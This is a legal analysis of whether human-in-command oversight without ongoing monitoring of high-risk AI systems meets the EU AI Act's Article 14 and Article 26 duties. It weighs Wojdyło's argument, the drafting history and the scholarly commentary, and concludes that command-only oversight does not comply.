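# Whether human-in-command oversight without ongoing monitoring meets EU duties for high-risk AI

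## Three models of human oversight and the duties under the AI Act

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means putting people in a position to follow what an AI system does, understand its results, and correct or stop it. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, or the AI Act) requires it for "high-risk" systems, which include many that affect people's jobs, schooling or access to essential services. The most distant form is human-in-command oversight, in which a person oversees the system as a whole and decides when and how to use it. Krzysztof Wojdyło of the law firm Wardyński & Partners has suggested, in an article for In Principle, *Human oversight of AI systems*, that this may be enough for at least part of the Act, without anyone following individual decisions. Whether he is right matters to organisations whose systems run too fast,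 or on too large a scale, for people to check case by case.

The less the overseer follows what the system is doing, the weaker the case for compliance. The AI Act requires that overseers be able to monitor a system's operation, so it is very hard to argue that someone complies if they know how the system works and can switch it off but never look at what it is doing. The case is better if they also watch totals and trends, at least where the organisation can correct a wrong output afterwards. It improves again if people examine some of the individual outputs. Where nobody can undo an output's effect on a person or the world, there is a serious argument that a person has to look at each output before it takes effect. This is an interpretation of the Act's text, since no court has ruled on the point, and the duties do not start to apply until December 2027.

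### What Article 14 requires, and of whom

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be high-risk. The first is that the system is a product, or the safety component of a product, that falls under the EU product laws in Annex I of the Act and must pass a third-party conformity assessment. The second is that its use is listed in Annex III. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the Annex III areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democracy.

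The Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity. For example, a company that buys a tool for screening job applicants is a deployer, and the software company that sells it is the provider.

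Human oversight has an article to itself, Article 14, in five paragraphs. The current wording is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. This timing matters for a distant overseer, because even a thorough review before launch is not oversight during use.

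Paragraph 2 gives the purpose of this oversight. It should keep the system from harming people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or at least make such harm less likely or less serious, especially where risks remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The risks covered include those from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.

Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

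Paragraph 4 is the heart of the article. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) properly understand what the system can and cannot do, and "duly monitor its operation", partly in order to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output;
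- (c) interpret the output correctly, for instance with the interpretation tools available;
- (d) decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or else disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

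On its face, paragraph 4 concerns what overseers are able to do. It does not specify how often they must do it or on how many cases, and the words "appropriate and proportionate" leave both open to argument. The human-in-command reading relies on that openness, but the five abilities do not support it equally. A person with general knowledge of the system and a stop button can plausibly claim to have ability (e). Ability (d), however, concerns particular situations, and it is hard to see how anyone could decide about a situation without knowing that it has arisen.

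Article 26 sets out duties for deployers. They must follow the provider's instructions for use, which include the oversight measures. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and they have their own monitoring duty. Wojdyło argues convincingly that deployers must oversee their systems, although no sentence in the Act says so outright. Read literally, Article 26 might only settle who does the overseeing if a deployer chooses to have any. But the duty to follow the instructions covers the oversight measures in them. Article 27 also requires certain deployers to describe how they implement human oversight when they assess a system's impact on fundamental rights, which would be strange if oversight were optional.

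A deployer is free to organise its own staff and resources, but not entirely free to choose its oversight model. If the provider's instructions require a person to review each output, a deployer who exercises only general oversight of the system breaches Article 26, even if Article 14 might have allowed the provider to require less.

### The three models

The labels that lawyers use for oversight models come from the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote in 2019. Article 14 uses none of these labels. The guidelines were voluntary, but the recitals of the Act (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) refer to them as a source of its principles.

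The web page *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces the group's definitions. Human-in-the-loop means a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group thought "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable". Human-on-the-loop means a person can intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation. Human-in-command means a person can oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it.

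AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency for the supervision of AI, restates the second half of the last definition in a guide for companies: being in command can include deciding not to use the system in a particular situation, setting how much discretion people keep while it runs, and making sure that they can override a decision it has made. So human-in-command oversight, as the expert group defines it, covers the system as a whole but can also extend to a single decision. AESIA also repeats the group's principle that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more demanding the testing and governance have to be.

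Wojdyło uses the same three names but defines them more precisely. With a human in the loop, the process cannot be completed unless a person takes a conscious, active part. With a human on the loop, the system decides by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. These definitions are more useful for legal purposes because one can check whether a decision can go through without anyone acting.

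For human-in-command, though, Wojdyło narrows the concept, assuming that the overseer supervises no specific process and controls only the system's aggregate behaviour. In the article's example, a system decides on employees' pay rises, and the overseer does not analyse individual decisions but only makes sure that the system as a whole keeps to a defined level of parity. If women and men receive similar rises on average, the overseer is satisfied and does not notice an employee whose rise the system wrongly refused.

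Wojdyło may legitimately stipulate a narrower definition of human-in-command oversight, and he announces that he is doing so. But the expert group's authority does not carry over to the narrower definition. Someone who cites the 2019 guidelines' recognition of human-in-command oversight to defend a parity-only check is relying on a definition that included the power to override a decision.

Other public bodies expect more of human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions. Its paper on automated decision-making, *TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025), defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system's operations, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. AESIA wants a human presence "at some point in the process" in which the system plays a part. Neither text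 is a binding interpretation of Article 14. The EDPS adopted its definition only for that paper, and AESIA states that its guide has no legal force. Still, both texts suggest that regulators mean more by human oversight than the narrow version.

### Four arrangements

"Without ongoing monitoring" can mean that nobody follows the system in operation at all, or that nobody follows individual cases but someone still watches the totals. The parity check is of the second kind, because a person has to compare figures from the running system. Wojdyło's wording also suggests the second kind, since it includes "trends" among the things an overseer should know, and nobody can learn a trend from a design document. A hurried reader could still take the argument as justifying the first kind, and the two should be assessed separately.

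Four arrangements cover the range. The pay-rise system serves for all of them here, although only the second row is Wojdyło's own example.

| Arrangement | What the overseer does | In the pay-rise system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Command only | Knows the system's design and can change or stop it, but does not follow its operation | The head of personnel knows which factors count towards a rise and can switch the system off |
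| 2. Command with aggregate monitoring | Also follows totals, rates and trends, but looks at no individual cases | The head of personnel also compares the average rises of women and men |
| 3. Selected case review | Adds human examination of some cases, chosen by sample, alert or complaint | Someone also reads a sample of refusals, and every refusal that an employee contests |
| 4. Full case review | A person examines every case before the output takes effect | Someone checks each proposed rise or refusal before the employee hears of it |

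The arrangements do not map one to one onto the three models. The first two are both human-in-command in the narrow sense, and the third is a looser form of human-on-the-loop. The fourth is human-on-the-loop if a rise goes through unless the reviewer objects, and human-in-the-loop if it needs the reviewer's approval. The expert group's own version of human-in-command has no fixed row, because the value of a power to override single decisions depends on how likely the overseer is to hear about them. This is a good reason to judge an arrangement mainly by what the overseer gets to see, rather than by its label.

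"Ongoing" is also imprecise. A monthly parity report is a form of monitoring, and a yearly one perhaps still is, but a year is a long time to leave a fault in a system that decides on pay every week.

### Where the law stands at the end of 2026

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before that date through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems in Annex I products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

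The same briefing cannot be right that the Parliament and the Council adopted the amending regulation on 29 May 2026, because the regulation's footnotes record the Parliament's position of 16 June and the Council's decision of 29 June, and the regulation is dated 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes.

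The Omnibus did not amend Article 14. The European Commission marks new and amended passages in its online text of the Act, and there are none in that article. Two other changes could still matter to some providers. The definition of a safety component is now narrower and excludes, for example, systems meant only for convenience or service efficiency. For certain Annex I products, the Commission may also limit particular requirements of the Act where the legislation covering the product already gives equivalent protection.

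There is little official guidance on oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), published on 19 May 2026, deal only with whether a system is high-risk. In the part on general principles, the Commission promises further guidelines on the requirements and on the obligations of providers and deployers, but these do not appear to have been published yet.

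The technical standard for human oversight is further along, but its number has changed. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, and those who follow it are presumed to comply with the law once the Official Journal cites it. In December 2025 AESIA still pointed companies to a draft called prEN 18229-1, which was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. The May 2026 version, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) by CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies that the Commission asked to do the work, covers only logging. Human oversight now has its own part, prEN 18229-3, which the German standards institute, DIN, published in draft on 7 August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with a public enquiry in Germany until 7 October.

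According to the table of contents that DIN has put online, the draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has clauses on how quickly people need to react, on cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and on testing for automation bias, as well as one each on "disregard", "override" and "reverse". So the drafters accept that some oversight happens after the fact, which supports the argument against constant monitoring. But in all three categories a person follows something that the system has done or is doing, and command-only oversight does not obviously fit any of them. It is unclear from the headings whether a retrospective review of totals would be enough.

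The standards could be published fairly quickly. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided, as an exceptional measure, to let these AI standards skip the formal vote if the enquiry goes well, and to leave the comments for the next version. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the legislators gave the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. By October 2026, only one of the standards, on quality management, had been published.

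The courts have not reached Article 14 either. As far as Smith (2026) could establish in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, two Bulgarian cases before the Court of Justice of the European Union are the first in the EU courts to invoke the Act's substantive provisions. One concerns automated mobile phone bills, and none of the seventeen questions listed in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) mentions Article 14. They mostly concern consumer law and Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

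The other case comes closer. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which lists the case as pending, the referring court has an expert's report produced with the help of software. It asks whether a "principle of human oversight/verification" allows it to rely on the report only if the expert checked the result by hand, or whether it is enough that the expert reviewed the result and adjusted the software's default settings. An answer might show how much human involvement the judges expect in general. But the questions depend on Article 86, and Smith thinks that neither case can succeed on that basis for now, so a ruling on what overseers must follow under Article 14 is probably some years away.

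Until then, the argument has to rest on the text. EU courts interpret a provision by its wording, context and purpose, the three methods that the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies to the code for general-purpose AI models. The courts also consider general principles of EU law, in particular proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should keep its practical effect.

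## The case for relying on general knowledge of the system

Wojdyło's argument concerns one of the five abilities in Article 14(4), the ability in point (e) to intervene in a system's operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state. His article for In Principle develops the argument in prose. As a list of premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly like this:

1. Providers must build high-risk systems so that an overseer can intervene in their operation or stop them.
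2. The aim of this requirement may be only to let the overseer correct a faulty system for the future, not to prevent the results of a particular case.
3. To correct a system for the future, the overseer needs to know its general method of operation, its parameters and its trends. There is generally no need to follow individual cases.
4. Human-in-command oversight gives the overseer this knowledge.
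5. So human-in-command oversight may be enough for Article 14(4)(e).

The "may" in steps 2 and 5 is Wojdyło's own. He "would not necessarily rule out" human-in-command oversight, but he calls human-on-the-loop oversight "certainly the safest solution" and presents his conclusions as only one possible interpretation of the Act. His practical advice is stricter than the argument. He advises organisations to always have human-in-command oversight, to add human-on-the-loop oversight to it, and, where outputs are irreversible, to have someone assess each one beforehand. The human-on-the-loop oversight can be fairly light, since he counts reviewing selected cases afterwards as a form of it. Citing him for the view that general knowledge is enough to comply with the Act would still overstate his position, because he raised this only as a possibility for one provision and did not recommend it.

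### Is the aim only to correct the system for the future?

The argument depends mainly on premise 2. Under this premise, point (e) is a requirement of corrective oversight, which fixes a faulty system for the future and does not try to prevent a particular output.

The wording gives this reading some support. Point (d) refers to "the output" and "any particular situation", so the legislators evidently had words for single outputs, but point (e) refers instead to "the operation" of the system and to "the system". If point (e) covered single outputs, it would repeat much of point (d). *Recital 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also fits this reading. Under it, people should be able to oversee how systems function and ensure that "their impacts are addressed over the system's lifecycle", which sounds more like long-run correction than a check on each decision.

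But the same recital provides, where appropriate, for mechanisms that help overseers decide "whether, when and how to intervene" to avoid negative consequences. It is hard to avoid a consequence by correcting the system afterwards. The requirement for a stop button also suggests that gradual improvement is not the only aim. Suppose a system that controls traffic signals starts showing green to crossing streams of cars. Someone who reads only monthly figures has the power to stop the system, but would not learn of the fault until accidents had been reported.

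So premise 2 is more plausible for some systems than for others. In the pay-rise example, a fault does its damage over weeks or months, and the employer can usually make up for a wrongly refused rise. Corrective oversight is a reasonable account of what a power to intervene is for there, but not where a fault can injure someone within seconds.

Premise 3 refers to trends, which implies that the overseer needs information from the running system, if only to find out that something is wrong. So even if every premise is right, the argument supports command with aggregate monitoring, not command alone.

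### Support from elsewhere in the Act

Proportionality is probably the most useful of the other provisions that a defender of human-in-command oversight can cite. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and Article 14(4) requires overseers to have the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Wojdyło distinguishes the two adjectives. Proportionality concerns how intensive a measure is, so an overseer might check a system that poses small risks only at intervals, but watch a highly autonomous one with serious effects all the time. Appropriateness concerns whether the measure suits the system. For example, if an organisation can easily undo what a system does, its overseer may not need the option of deciding beforehand not to use it. On this basis, an organisation could argue that aggregate figures are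 proportionate oversight for a system whose errors are small and easy to correct.

However, Article 14 applies only to systems that the legislators already regard as high-risk, so Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, expect the demands on oversight to be high in general. (They finished their draft in April 2024, working from the provisional agreement on the Act, whose wording on these points is close to the final text.) They also think oversight should become more demanding as automation increases. This is a problem for human-in-command oversight, because organisations want it mainly for systems that run by themselves. The Act contains no scale of autonomy, but Griesel and Matschak expect organisations to use the one in a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 22989. The scale runs from no automation at level 0 to systems that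 can change their own goals at level 6. The pay-rise system would be at about level 5, where a system performs its whole task without outside intervention.

Wojdyło himself warns against using "appropriate" as a reason to leave out a measure. He thinks that whatever an organisation adjusts, there must still be actual human oversight, a way for a person to halt the system, and a way to prevent or reverse its undesirable effects. Proportionality can probably justify weekly or monthly monitoring instead of constant monitoring, but it is much harder to see how it could justify no monitoring at all.

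A defender can also rely on the word "enabled" in Article 14(4), since a person may be able to stop a machine without watching it constantly. Wojdyło notes that the Act does not expressly require providers to build systems that can run only under supervision. The negotiations also offer some support. According to Griesel and Matschak, the European Parliament wanted to require deployers to implement human oversight in accordance with Article 14 to the extent that they controlled the system, but the final Act left out this stricter duty.

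The better explanation of "enabled" is that Article 14 is addressed to providers, who cannot make a deployer's staff look at anything, so their duty could hardly have been phrased another way. A stop button alone also doesn't enable overseers to stop a system at the right moment, because if no information about a failure reaches them, they can do so only by luck.

Melanie Fink, who teaches European law at Leiden University, appears to take a similarly demanding view in a chapter on Article 14 published in May 2026. According to the university's *Human in the loop* (2026), the chapter groups the requirements for "effective" oversight under three markers: the overseer's authority, their comprehension of the system, and the environment in which they work. A person with general knowledge and a stop button has authority and at least some comprehension, but may work in an environment that gives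 them neither the time nor the information to use them. Fink describes civil servants in roughly this position, who are formally accountable for decisions they cannot meaningfully influence, and says their organisation has set them up to fail.

The two-person check on biometric matches in Article 14(5) supports the argument by contrast. If Article 14(4) already obliged someone to check every output of every high-risk system, there would have been less need for a special rule. The exception for law enforcement and border control also supports the argument. The Council's Presidency proposed keeping it in a negotiating note, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023), because law enforcement authorities needed to keep using AI in their "vital work". Governments apparently saw the check as a special burden rather than something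 the Act would require of them anyway. Wojdyło identifies another requirement for a human in the loop in Article 5(1)(d), which allows certain systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime only if they support a human assessment.

This inference is good but narrow. Under paragraph 5, the double check applies "in addition" to the measures that paragraph 3 requires, which leaves open what those measures are. A special rule that two people must confirm every match is compatible with a general rule that one person must look at some outputs, or at least watch the totals. Wojdyło also accepts that the Act can require case review without expressly saying so. He infers from Article 14(4)(d), which does not expressly mention case review, that overseers must be able to assess irreversible outputs one by one.

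Article 26(3) matters less to this case. It lets deployers decide how to use their own staff and resources when they put the provider's oversight measures into practice. Wojdyło reads this as flexibility about how to carry out those measures, not whether to do so. On that reading, a deployer can decide which department reads the monthly figures, for instance, but can't simply choose the lightest oversight model available. Griesel and Matschak add that the Act does not settle how many qualified people a deployer needs, or whether it may hand the task to an outside firm. But since deployers are bound by the instructions for use, the provider has to make the case for human-in-command oversight first.

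### Systems that make too many decisions to check

The practical case for human-in-command oversight is that some systems make far too many decisions for anyone to review. If a system makes 100,000 decisions a day and a person needs two minutes to review each, the deployer would need more than 400 people working eight hours without a break, and would gain little from using the system. While the Act was in preparation, the European Parliament observed in an opinion, quoted by Laux and Ruschemeier in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), that using a human in the loop as a corrective "is not feasible in all cases".

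In the same passage, the Parliament called for safety by design and for "meaningful human oversight" by properly trained people. It did not conclude that overseers could do less. The arithmetic rules out only a review of every case. The deployer can still have someone examine a few hundred sensibly chosen cases a day. Wojdyło gives the example of a system that classifies alarm notifications, with rules that select those within certain parameters for a person to analyse in detail. He also accepts that overseers may use other software, as long as they themselves remain aware of how the system is operating. The impossibility of checking every case would justify checking none only if sampling and alert systems were also impracticable, which will seldom be true.

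Wojdyło is largely unpersuaded by the argument from volume. He thinks that if a system's design conflicts with Article 14, the provider should generally change the design, and that real oversight may require some loss of speed. This would be expensive for providers of systems designed to process many cases quickly, and it is uncertain how strongly regulators will insist on it. But it is a natural reading of a law that makes human oversight a condition of selling the system. A provider's claim that its product is too fast to oversee is a reason to slow the product down as well as a reason to relax the rule.

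### What changed between 2020 and the final text

The drafting history helps the argument more than the wording of Article 14 alone would suggest. In its White Paper on AI of 2020, the European Commission listed four forms that human oversight might take, which Griesel and Matschak describe:

- a person reviews and validates the output before it takes effect;
- the output takes effect at once, but a person can review and revise it afterwards;
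- a person monitors the system while it operates and can intervene in real time or switch it off;
- the designers build in limits, so that in certain conditions the system stops or hands the decision to a person.

The Commission used the refusal of social security benefits as its example of prior validation. For the refusal of a credit card, it thought later review might be enough. So even before there was a bill, the Commission did not assume that a person must approve every decision in advance. Griesel and Matschak also point out that the legislators did not carry the idea of prior validation into Article 14. They conclude that prior validation does not seem necessary, and that it remains open whether overseers must follow a system in real time.

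However, none of the forms of oversight listed in the Commission's White Paper closely resembles an overseer who knows only the system's general behaviour. Later review still examines individual decisions, and the person who can switch the system off monitors it while it runs. Built-in limits come closest because nobody has to follow each case, but the designers have decided in advance when the system must stop. The list was not exhaustive, so the absence of human-in-command oversight does not rule it out. The White Paper therefore offers little support for general knowledge as a substitute for case review, although it is evidence against making such review compulsory.

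The Commission's proposal followed in April 2021. A comparison of its wording, as the Berkman Klein Center's *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021) reproduces it, with the current text from the European Commission shows how Article 14(4) became more flexible:

| | 2021 proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Opening words | "as appropriate to the circumstances" | "as appropriate and proportionate" |
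| Understanding | "fully understand the capacities and limitations" | "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" |
| Monitoring | "be able to duly monitor its operation" | The same words |
| Anomalies | Overseers can detect and address signs of them "as soon as possible" | Monitoring is "in view of detecting and addressing" them, with no mention of speed |

The change from "fully" to "properly" makes it easier to argue that general knowledge of the system is sufficient understanding. Griesel and Matschak, citing the legal scholar Lena Enqvist, explain that complete understanding of a partly autonomous system would be barely achievable, if at all. The removal of "as soon as possible" also supports the argument, since an overseer who works from periodic figures will usually notice an anomaly some time after it begins. But the negotiations did not remove the ability to monitor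 the system's operation, and whether aggregate figures are enough for that is a separate question under point (a).

Another change to the text is less helpful to this argument. The Parliament wanted to put proportionality into paragraph 1, so that people would oversee systems effectively "as proportionate to the risks". The negotiators moved it to paragraph 3, where it applies to the oversight measures, so paragraph 1 still requires without qualification that people can oversee the system effectively. An organisation may choose modest measures, but it would struggle to defend ineffective oversight as proportionate.

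The Parliament also proposed an exception to the stop requirement in point (e) for cases where human interference would increase the risks or harm the system's performance. The negotiators rejected it. Griesel and Matschak regret this because stopping some systems could be dangerous, such as one that monitors a patient's vital signs during an operation. The final text deals with this danger only by requiring that the system can come to a halt "in a safe state". The legislators thus passed up a chance to say that people should not intervene where the machine does better alone.

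None of this is strong evidence. The Act does not define "appropriate" or "proportionate", and the successive drafts indicate that the legislators were moving towards flexibility, but not how much they meant to allow.

### Oversight without a part in each decision

A more theoretical source of support is the distinction Baum and Laux (2026) draw in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* between two ways a person can affect a decision. They call a person's involvement constitutive if the process cannot produce an output without them, and compare the person to a gate. Involvement is corrective if the process produces outputs by default, but the person can step in to prevent, modify or override an output, or to change the process itself. In this role, the person is more like a switch. For Baum and Laux, this distinction separates human-in-the-loop from human-on-the-loop involvement.

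Baum and Laux classify human oversight as corrective. They write that an overseer can intervene "without being involved in every individual decision", and they doubt that approving every decision counts as oversight if the person merely clicks through. This part of their account supports Wojdyło. If they are right, the overseer's absence from individual decisions is not in itself a flaw in human-in-command oversight, because taking part in those decisions is not what makes someone an overseer.

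They even describe a form of involvement, which they call asynchronous, that closely resembles premise 2. A person periodically reviews the system's operation, for example through daily logs or weekly audits, and then adjusts its parameters or has it retrained. This is meant to change the system's future behaviour, not to correct the decision it has just made. The head of personnel who compares average rises each month and has the software corrected would fit this description quite well.

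The other half of the account is a problem for relying on general knowledge alone. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, "to consciously monitor operations and intervene, if necessary", so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. Oversight in this sense means supervising a running system, so someone who studied the design last year and has had no news of the system since is not in a position to do it.

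What Baum and Laux call anticipatory involvement comes closest to avoiding the need for ongoing monitoring. A person sets limits for the system beforehand and does not monitor it while it is in use. In their example, emergency braking in a self-driving car happens too fast for anyone to correct, but a person can adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand. The person must still be able to inspect how the system has behaved and revise the limits accordingly. If nobody can revisit a choice during the system's life, Baum and Laux regard it as ordinary design, not human involvement. They also leave open whether a given case counts as human oversight, since that depends on whether the person meets the definition of an overseer.

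Baum and Laux use "corrective" more broadly than premise 2 does. For them, it includes stopping a single output before it takes effect, and only a person who can intervene that early can save the individual decision. In premise 2, corrective oversight concerns only the system's future behaviour, so their conclusion that oversight is corrective does not endorse the premise. They set out to build a general taxonomy, not to interpret the Act's terms, but they do apply it to Article 14 and conclude that overseers there need a genuine capacity to monitor and intervene.

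Other legal scholars support the argument more on the wording of the Act than on its merits. Laux and Ruschemeier think that the Act leaves "ample discretion" to those who develop and use AI, even once harmonised standards exist. Griesel and Matschak also find that providers and deployers have a lot of leeway, but they call it "more than questionable" whether such flexible rules suit high-risk systems. According to Leiden University, Fink thinks that people are not very good at double-checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs, which weakens the case for making them review every one. But she also thinks that humans can give the people affected the hearing they are entitled to. An overseer who sees only averages cannot do that, because averages don't show individual cases.

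At most, the argument shows that Article 14(4)(e), taken alone, does not require review of individual cases. An overseer probably has the ability described in point (e) if they receive regular figures from the running system, understand the system well enough to recognise a fault from those figures, and have the authority to change or stop it. This holds only where faults develop slowly enough for the overseer to see them in the figures in time. Point (e) also never applies alone, because the same overseer must be able to monitor the system's operation under point (a) and decide about particular situations under point (d).

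## Whether the monitoring duties allow it

The monitoring duties rule out human-in-command oversight without ongoing monitoring. They allow human-in-command oversight with aggregate monitoring if the figures arrive often enough and can reveal the faults that matter. Wojdyło's article for In Principle lists monitoring and anomaly detection among the elements of oversight, but does not test the human-in-command reading against these duties. It compares the three models only with points (d) and (e) of Article 14(4), while monitoring comes under point (a) and deployers have a separate monitoring duty in Article 26(5). Wojdyło does conclude that the Act can be read as setting a standard under which the overseer will "monitor the ongoing work of the system", which is more than command alone provides, although he thinks proportionality can change how intensively.

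### Whether deployers must exercise oversight at all

The Act does not expressly require deployers to have anyone oversee a system while it is running. Wojdyło calls this an "essential defect" and proposes adding a sentence that would require deployers to ensure effective human oversight for as long as they use the system.

Article 26(2) sets standards for overseers, but read literally it does not require an employer to appoint one, so the pay-rise system could run without any. Wojdyło notes that the deployer's organisational freedom under Article 26(3) could support this reading, as could the special rule on biometric matches in Article 14(5), which might suggest that human checks are voluntary elsewhere. The Parliament's failed attempt to write such a duty into the Act could support it too. Inferring the duty from context would also raise a problem of fairness, because deployers can be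 fined for infringing Article 26 and EU law requires a clear legal basis for penalties.

Wojdyło nevertheless thinks that deployers have the duty. His best argument is that Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, and Article 13(3)(d) requires those instructions to set out the human oversight measures. So if the instructions for the pay-rise system provide for a trained person to read a weekly report, the employer must have one read it.

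He also reads Article 26(2) itself as imposing the duty, though he finds it "poorly worded". The phrase "shall assign" supports his reading, because an employer who assigns oversight to nobody has not done what the article requires. Article 27 adds some support, since it requires certain deployers to describe their oversight.

The recitals are weaker evidence because they cannot create duties by themselves. Recital 66 treats human oversight as one of the requirements necessary to reduce the risks effectively. Under recital 73, people should be able to ensure that systems "are used as intended", but that recital is about how providers design systems. Wojdyło can still fairly cite both recitals for the purpose of the rules. If every deployer could opt out of human oversight, it would end when the provider sold the system, which is when the risks to people begin.

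Wojdyło is probably right, and the European Commission appears to agree. A non-binding summary on its *Article 26* page lists competent human oversight among the things deployers must ensure.

The gap in the wording matters less for monitoring than it first seems, because Article 26(5) provides expressly and unconditionally that deployers "shall monitor the operation" of the system. A deployer who won the whole argument about Article 26(2) would still have to monitor. Wojdyło mentions monitoring by deployers only briefly, as part of oversight "in the broader sense". Article 26(5) does not require a human to do this monitoring, so on its own it might permit a deployer to leave the job to software. The requirement for human involvement comes from Article 14(1), under which natural persons oversee the system, and from Article 26(2).

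### What each duty requires, and how often

The duties fall on two different parties, and most of them come without a timetable.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What they must do | When or how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(1) | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | For the whole period of use; no interval |
| Article 14(4)(a) | Provider | Enable overseers to monitor operation and to detect and address anomalies | No interval |
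| Article 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor operation on the basis of the instructions for use | No interval |
| Article 26(5) | Deployer | Inform the provider or distributor and the authority of a risk, and suspend use | Information "without undue delay" |
| Article 26(5) | Deployer | Report a serious incident | Immediately |
| Article 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | Over the system's lifetime |
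| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs that are under its control | For at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| Article 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use | Over the system's lifetime |

The Digital Omnibus regulation changed only one item on this list, the rules on the provider's monitoring plan in Article 72. It left Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 unchanged, but added Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines. A document on IPEX, the platform where the EU's parliaments exchange information, lists guidelines on post-market monitoring among those in preparation.

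The phrase "during the period in which they are in use" in Article 14(1) sets how long oversight must be possible, but not how often anyone must check the system. If an employer uses the pay-rise system for three years, people must be able to oversee it for three years, but daily, weekly and monthly checks all fit that wording.

The rule on logs indirectly limits the interval between reviews. If an employer keeps logs for the six-month minimum and reviews the figures once a year, half of the year's logs may be gone by the time someone investigates an odd total. Six months is also enough only if it suits the system's purpose, so an employer who prefers yearly reviews would at least have to keep the logs longer.

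The deadlines for reporting risks give limited guidance on how often a deployer must check a system, because they run from when the deployer has reason to suspect a risk. A deployer who rarely checks therefore doesn't miss them. Still, the deadlines suggest the pace the legislators had in mind, and a duty to report serious incidents "immediately" is hard to reconcile with checking the averages once a year. A sensible interval between checks depends mainly on how much harm a fault could do in that time. It might be a month for pay rises and less than a second for a system that controls machinery.

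Some deployers will be exempt from these duties for years, or permanently. Under Article 111(2), as amended by the European Parliament and Council, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant start date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. The start date for the pay-rise system is 2 December 2027. According to recital 39 of the amending regulation, if one unit is lawfully on the market by then, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. An employer could therefore start using an old model of the system in 2029 without having to monitor it under the Act. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

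### Why command only fails

Article 26(5) also obliges deployers to act when a risk appears, and the simplest argument against command only starts there. It goes like this:

1. A deployer must suspend the system if it has reason to consider that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.
2. Some of these risks become apparent only after the system is in use. The provider should already have dealt with those that it could foresee from the design.
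3. The deployer can have reason to suspect such a risk only if it learns something about what the system is doing or what effects it is having.
4. Under command only, the overseer knows the design and has a stop button, but receives no information from the running system.
5. So the overseer can suspend the system in time only if someone else happens to raise the alarm.

The deployer's duty to monitor applies whether or not it has reason to suspect a risk. The duty to suspend applies only when it has such a reason, so a defender of command-only oversight might argue that the overseer never has one and therefore does not have to do anything. That interpretation would ignore the duty to monitor and let a deployer reduce its duties by looking less. EU courts are unlikely to accept an interpretation that deprives the provision of its practical effect.

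The words "have reason to consider" may further weaken the defender's position. They could refer to what the deployer actually suspects or to what it ought to suspect from the information it holds. On the second reading, an employer with months of logs showing an obvious fault has reason to suspect a risk even if nobody has opened them. The rule on serious incidents, by contrast, applies where deployers "have identified" an incident, which sounds more like actual knowledge.

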